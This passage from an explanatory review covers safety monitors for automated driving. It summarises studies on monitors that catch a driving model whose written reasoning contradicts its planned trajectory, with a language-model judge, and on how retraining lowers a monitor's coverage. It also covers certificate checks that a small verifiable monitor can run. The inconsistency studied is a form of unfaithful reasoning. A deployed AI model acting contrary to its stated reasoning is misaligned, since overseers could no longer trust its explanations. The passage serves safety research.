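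Only about 11 of the images contained a hazardous misperception, so the monitor's failure to catch any of them is weak evidence. A monitor that flagged 3.2% of images at random would also miss all 11 about 70% of the time. The neural network caught most of the hazardous misperceptions, but it flagged 77% of the images, so it may have done no better than chance either.

Salvi and colleagues conclude that the fuzzy monitor increased safety more than the other monitors while maintaining availability. Their figures support only the claim about availability, and the monitor reduces availability only slightly because it rarely raises an alarm. They suggest that the safety gain was small because they had already excluded the unreliable conditions. This can explain little, since the detector still missed an object in 41% of the remaining images. The comparison between monitors is also uncertain,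 because safety gain and residual hazard should add up to the same total for every monitor, but the published totals range from 0.396 to 0.475 in the results for all misperceptions.

### When a driving model does not do what it says

Some driving models write brief reasoning before they plan a trajectory. A model might write that it will slow down for a red light and then plan to keep its speed. Software can compare the reasoning with the plan without knowing the ground truth about the scene, but the comparison is useful for safety only if plans that contradict the reasoning tend to be dangerous.

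Yu, Feng and Elbaum (2026), in *Drive the Thoughts*, tested this on Alpamayo 1.5, an open model from NVIDIA that plans the next 6.4 seconds of driving. They collected 150 pairs of reasoning and trajectory from a simulator that reconstructs real drives. Two of the researchers labelled the pairs by hand, in two stages:

1. They judged the reasoning without looking at the trajectory. It counted as reliable if the scene supported it, the proposed manoeuvre was safe and the reasons fitted the manoeuvre. This was true of 100 pairs. Most of the other 50 described something that the camera images did not support, such as a vehicle ahead that was really in the next lane.
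2. They judged the trajectories of all pairs. A trajectory was inconsistent if it contradicted, omitted or clearly departed from the stated manoeuvre. Separately, they marked it as unsafe if driving it would create a hazard.

One person labelled most of the pairs. A second person independently labelled 10 of them and agreed with the first on reliability in 9 cases and on consistency and safety in all 10.

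Of the 100 pairs with reliable reasoning, 26 had an inconsistent trajectory. Seven of these were unsafe (27%), compared with 2 of the 74 consistent ones (3%). With so few cases, the 95% confidence intervals are wide, at about 14–46% and 1–9%, but they do not overlap. Inconsistency therefore seems to be a warning sign in this set, although most inconsistent trajectories were safe.

Yu and colleagues built three kinds of monitor to detect the inconsistencies automatically. The simplest translates the reasoning and the trajectory into actions from a fixed list and compares them. It caught 9 of the 26 inconsistencies and wrongly flagged 13 of the 74 consistent pairs. The second gives the reasoning and the planned positions to a language model, which scores how well they match. With Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 as the judge, it caught 18 and wrongly flagged 15. The third also gives the judge the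 car's planned distance from the centre of its lane, based on a detailed map. With the same judge, it caught 21 and wrongly flagged 4.

The lane information helps because a bend can look like a change of direction. In one example, the model planned to move left around a rubbish bin. The road curved right, so the trajectory ended 6.58 metres to the right of the car's initial heading, which seemed to contradict the plan. But relative to the lane, the car moved from 0.96 metres right of the centre to 0.54 metres left of it.

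The researchers then counted how many unsafe trajectories each monitor flagged. For comparison, they used a headway monitor, which ignores the reasoning and raises an alarm if another road user is inside the area the car could reach within two seconds. They collected 15 more unsafe trajectories from hazardous scenes.

| Monitor | Unsafe trajectories flagged, of 9 | Safe trajectories flagged, of 91 | Further unsafe trajectories flagged, of 15 |
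|---|---|---|---|
| Human consistency labels | 7 | 19 | 10 |
| With lane information, Claude Opus 5.5 | 7 | 18 | 7 |
| Without lane information, Claude Opus 5.5 | 5 | 28 | 7 |
| Fixed list of actions | 2 | 20 | 4 |
| Two-second headway | 4 | 33 | 4 |

The headway monitor flagged 37 of the 100 trajectories. The same number of random alarms would have caught three or four of the nine unsafe trajectories, about as many as the monitor caught. The best consistency monitor caught seven with 25 alarms. The researchers caution that stronger safety monitors, which their simulator could not support, might have done better than the headway monitor.

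The first row of the table gives the result for a monitor that detects inconsistency as well as the human labellers do. The best automatic monitor already matched them on the 100 pairs, so a more accurate judge would hardly improve the detection of unsafe trajectories there. About three in four alarms would still be false because many contradictions are harmless, and no consistency monitor can be expected to catch a dangerous trajectory that is consistent with its reasoning.

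Using these monitors in a car would raise further difficulties. Yu and colleagues removed the unreliable reasoning by hand, and the 50 pairs they removed included 8 of the full set's 17 unsafe trajectories. A monitor in a car would also have to be fast, because the model makes a new plan ten times per second. With lane information, the fastest text-generating judge they timed typically took 3.75 seconds. A judge that outputs only probabilities took about 0.1 seconds, but wrongly flagged 22 of the 74 consistent pairs. The researchers tested all the monitors on recorded plans, without letting an alarm change the driving, so the study does not show whether acting on the alarms would prevent accidents.

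### How a better controller can make the car less safe

To estimate the accident rate of a monitored car, developers might test the driving software and the monitor separately and combine the results:

crash rate with monitor = crash rate without monitor × (1 − coverage)

If the software alone would crash once every million kilometres and the monitor prevents 99% of crashes, the car should crash once every 100 million kilometres. Measuring these two factors takes far less driving than measuring the final crash rate directly. When developers retrain the software, they would need to remeasure only its crash rate without the monitor.

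Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022), in *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, call this solution illusory because a monitor's coverage depends on the software it protects. A monitor prevents some kinds of crash more easily than others. If retraining mainly removes the kinds that the monitor prevents easily, the monitor will prevent a smaller share of the crashes that remain.

They demonstrated this in the Carla simulator. The controller was a single neural network that learned to drive by trial and error and turned sensor data directly into driving commands. They saved it at five stages of training, C1 to C5, and used the same monitor with each. The monitor used no machine learning. It estimated the distance and relative speed of objects ahead from two successive scans by a simulated lidar, a sensor the controller did not use, and triggered emergency braking if the car came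 too close.

Each controller drove 2,400 scenarios, made up of 150 routes, four traffic settings and four random variations. The default setting had 30 pedestrians and 15 vehicles, and the others doubled the pedestrians, the vehicles or both. The researchers tested each scenario in two steps:

1. The controller drove without the monitor until it crashed or reached its destination, while the software recorded its actions.
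2. The software replayed the recorded drive with the monitor. If the drive had ended in a crash, the monitor could brake during the last two seconds before it. Any earlier alarm counted as false and did not affect the car.

The replay ensured that both runs reached the same dangerous moment. If the monitor had been able to brake throughout, an early false alarm might have slowed the car enough to avoid the hazard altogether. These were the results in the default traffic setting.

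| | C1 | C2 | C3 | C4 | C5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crashes per km without the monitor | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.66 | 0.54 | 0.29 |
| Coverage | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.57 |
| Crashes per km with the monitor | 0.228 | 0.120 | 0.205 | 0.151 | 0.125 |

The monitor made every version of the car safer. Without the monitor, the car crashed 42% less often with C5 than with C2, but with the monitor, it crashed slightly more often with C5.

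With C2, the monitor prevented 0.38 crashes per kilometre and failed to prevent 0.12. With C5, it prevented about 0.165 and failed to prevent 0.125. The additional training therefore reduced only the number of crashes that the monitor would have prevented anyway.

A rise from 0.120 to 0.125 could be due to chance, but in all four traffic settings, coverage was 14 to 19 percentage points lower with C5 than with C2, and the monitored car crashed more often. The difference was largest with twice as many vehicles, where C5 crashed 26% less often than C2 without the monitor but 18% more often with it.

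Averaged over the four settings, the car with C5 and the monitor crashed 0.174 times per kilometre. Developers who had measured coverage with C2 and assumed that it stayed constant would have predicted 0.107, which is 39% too low.

The experiment also left out how a monitor's false alarms can make a car less safe. With C5 in default traffic, the false alarm rate was 0.006 per frame, or one every 17 seconds on average at ten frames per second. These alarms had no effect in the simulation, but on a road each might have caused hard braking and sometimes a collision from behind. Terrosi and colleagues note that a controller could also learn bold manoeuvres that would be safe if the monitor did not interrupt them by braking.

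The simulated car was immature and crashed far more often than any real product, which let the researchers count many crashes in a short time. They do not expect the same numbers elsewhere, and they do not claim that the effect is common. Their result proves that it can occur, so a safety case cannot assume that it is rare or impossible.

Developers therefore have to retest the software and monitor together after every retraining. In the study, about 90 crashes per controller would have been enough for an 80% chance of detecting a fall in coverage from 0.76 to 0.57, with a 5% chance of a false result. C5 on its own would produce that many in about 300 kilometres. A mature car that would crash once in 100,000 kilometres would need 9 million kilometres of simulated driving, unless developers concentrated on dangerous scenarios.

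The same could happen to the map check. Suppose retraining makes the network in the invented example immune to glare, dirty lenses and every other cause that also spoils the road prediction. The network would miss half as many pedestrians, but the map check would catch only 2% of the remaining misses instead of 41%. A safety case that still cited the 41% coverage would be wrong even though the network had improved.

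### Why a monitor may not be verifiable, tolerant and sensitive at once

Joint tests on real roads are even more expensive. Jackson, Richmond and colleagues (2021), in *Certified Control*, cite an estimate that automated cars would have to drive 275 million miles to show with 95% confidence that they have a lower rate of fatal crashes than human drivers. Any change to the code invalidates this evidence. The group, mainly from MIT and the Toyota Research Institute, would therefore prefer a monitor whose protection engineers can prove. For this, they say, a monitor needs three properties:

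- It is *verifiable* if it is small and simple enough for a mathematical proof or exhaustive testing.
- It is *tolerant* if it intervenes only when the proposed action is really dangerous.
- It is *sensitive* if it keeps the car safe in a wide range of typical conditions.

They argue that a conventional monitor, which interprets the sensor data itself, cannot have all three. A simple program can prevent every collision by never letting the car move, or avoid every false alarm by never intervening. A monitor that avoids both kinds of error has to distinguish real obstacles from harmless objects, and the perception software that can do this is too complex to verify.

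In snow, for example, flakes close to the car reflect the lidar's beams. If the monitor treats these reflections as obstacles, it will brake the car on an empty road. A crude filter that removes them may also remove reflections from a real obstacle. A better filter could avoid both errors, but engineers would then have to verify it.

Existing systems make different compromises. Automatic emergency braking uses radar to detect when a vehicle ahead is too close, but it may brake too late to prevent a collision. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of rules for safe distances and right of way, can be both tolerant and sensitive, but it needs the car's full perception system to locate other road users, and that system is hard to verify.

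This argument rests on experience, not proof, and Jackson and colleagues say only that the conflict seems inevitable. Other results are consistent with the argument. The simple lidar monitor of Terrosi and colleagues missed between a quarter and almost half of the crashes and still raised frequent false alarms. The Intel Labs monitor that checks only whether something solid is in the way did much better, but relied on two neural networks for the unclear cases.

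### Certificates that a simple monitor can check

The proposed remedy relies on the fact that checking an answer is often easier than finding it. The main driving system has to find evidence that its next action is safe and put it into a *certificate*. The monitor only checks the certificate. For driving straight ahead, this works as follows:

1. The main system analyses the lidar data and filters out the reflections from snowflakes.
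2. It selects lidar points that show the lane ahead is clear and sends them to the monitor with the proposed action. The lidar signs each point cryptographically, so the main system can leave points out but cannot invent them.
3. The monitor checks that every point is at least the car's stopping distance away, that the points span the full width and height of the lane, and that the gaps between them are small enough.
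4. If any check fails, the monitor blocks the action or replaces it with a safer one.

A lidar point is evidence that the path to it is clear, since the beam must have travelled there without hitting anything closer. Any obstacle within the stopping distance that is wider and taller than the gaps between beams would have blocked at least one beam. If the main system misclassifies a real obstacle as snow and removes its points, the certificate has a hole and the monitor rejects it.

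The monitor for this check has 32 lines of code, compared with 2,162 for the controller that prepares the certificate. Jackson and colleagues proved by hand that the monitor's code follows its specification, and also proved that the specification rules out obstacles above the given size. They then tested the system on a one-tenth-scale model car. The monitor accepted certificates when the researchers dropped confetti in front of the car to represent snow. It rejected certificates when they made the controller filter out plastic cables that represented fallen branches. These trials demonstrate the principle but do not measure detection or false alarm rates.

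The proof covers only obstacles that are both wider and taller than the gaps in the lidar scan, so the monitor may miss a thin pole or a slanted branch. The gaps between rows also grow with distance because the lidar scans at fixed vertical angles. If the rows are two degrees apart, the gap is about 35 centimetres at 10 metres. At 30 metres, roughly the distance a car needs to stop from 50 km/h, it is more than a metre, and a small child could fit into it. The monitor also cannot distinguish a paper bag from a rock of the same size, and it does not detect a pedestrian about to step off the pavement because it checks only the lane.

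The car's safety still depends on parts that the monitor does not check, including the sensors, brakes and steering. The prototype did not yet include signatures for lidar points, although a timing test suggested that signing and checking 100 points would take only about 1.4 milliseconds. The monitor also needs the lane's location. Jackson and colleagues designed a separate certificate for this based on camera images, but they had not verified its monitor, and it failed when lane markings were faded or hidden behind other cars. A version that combined the camera with lidar relied on the controller's estimate of the ground surface, which the monitor could not check.

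A certificate can also cause unnecessary stops. If a bug prevents the controller from assembling good evidence, the monitor will stop the car even though the road is clear. The researchers consider this reasonable in general but acknowledge that it is a problem when stopping is risky. They suggest combining evidence from successive certificates so that a brief gap in the data would not stop the car.

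The approach also requires a controller that can justify its actions with evidence that a simple program can check. A network that turns sensor data directly into driving commands, like the one Terrosi and colleagues trained, does not normally produce such evidence.

Where a certificate is possible, its guarantee still holds after developers retrain the controller, because a correct monitor will not accept a certificate if an obstacle of the specified size is in the lane within the stopping distance. But the retrained controller may produce more certificates that fail the monitor's check, or have more accidents that the guarantee does not cover, such as collisions with people who step into the lane. Developers would still need a new joint test to measure both.
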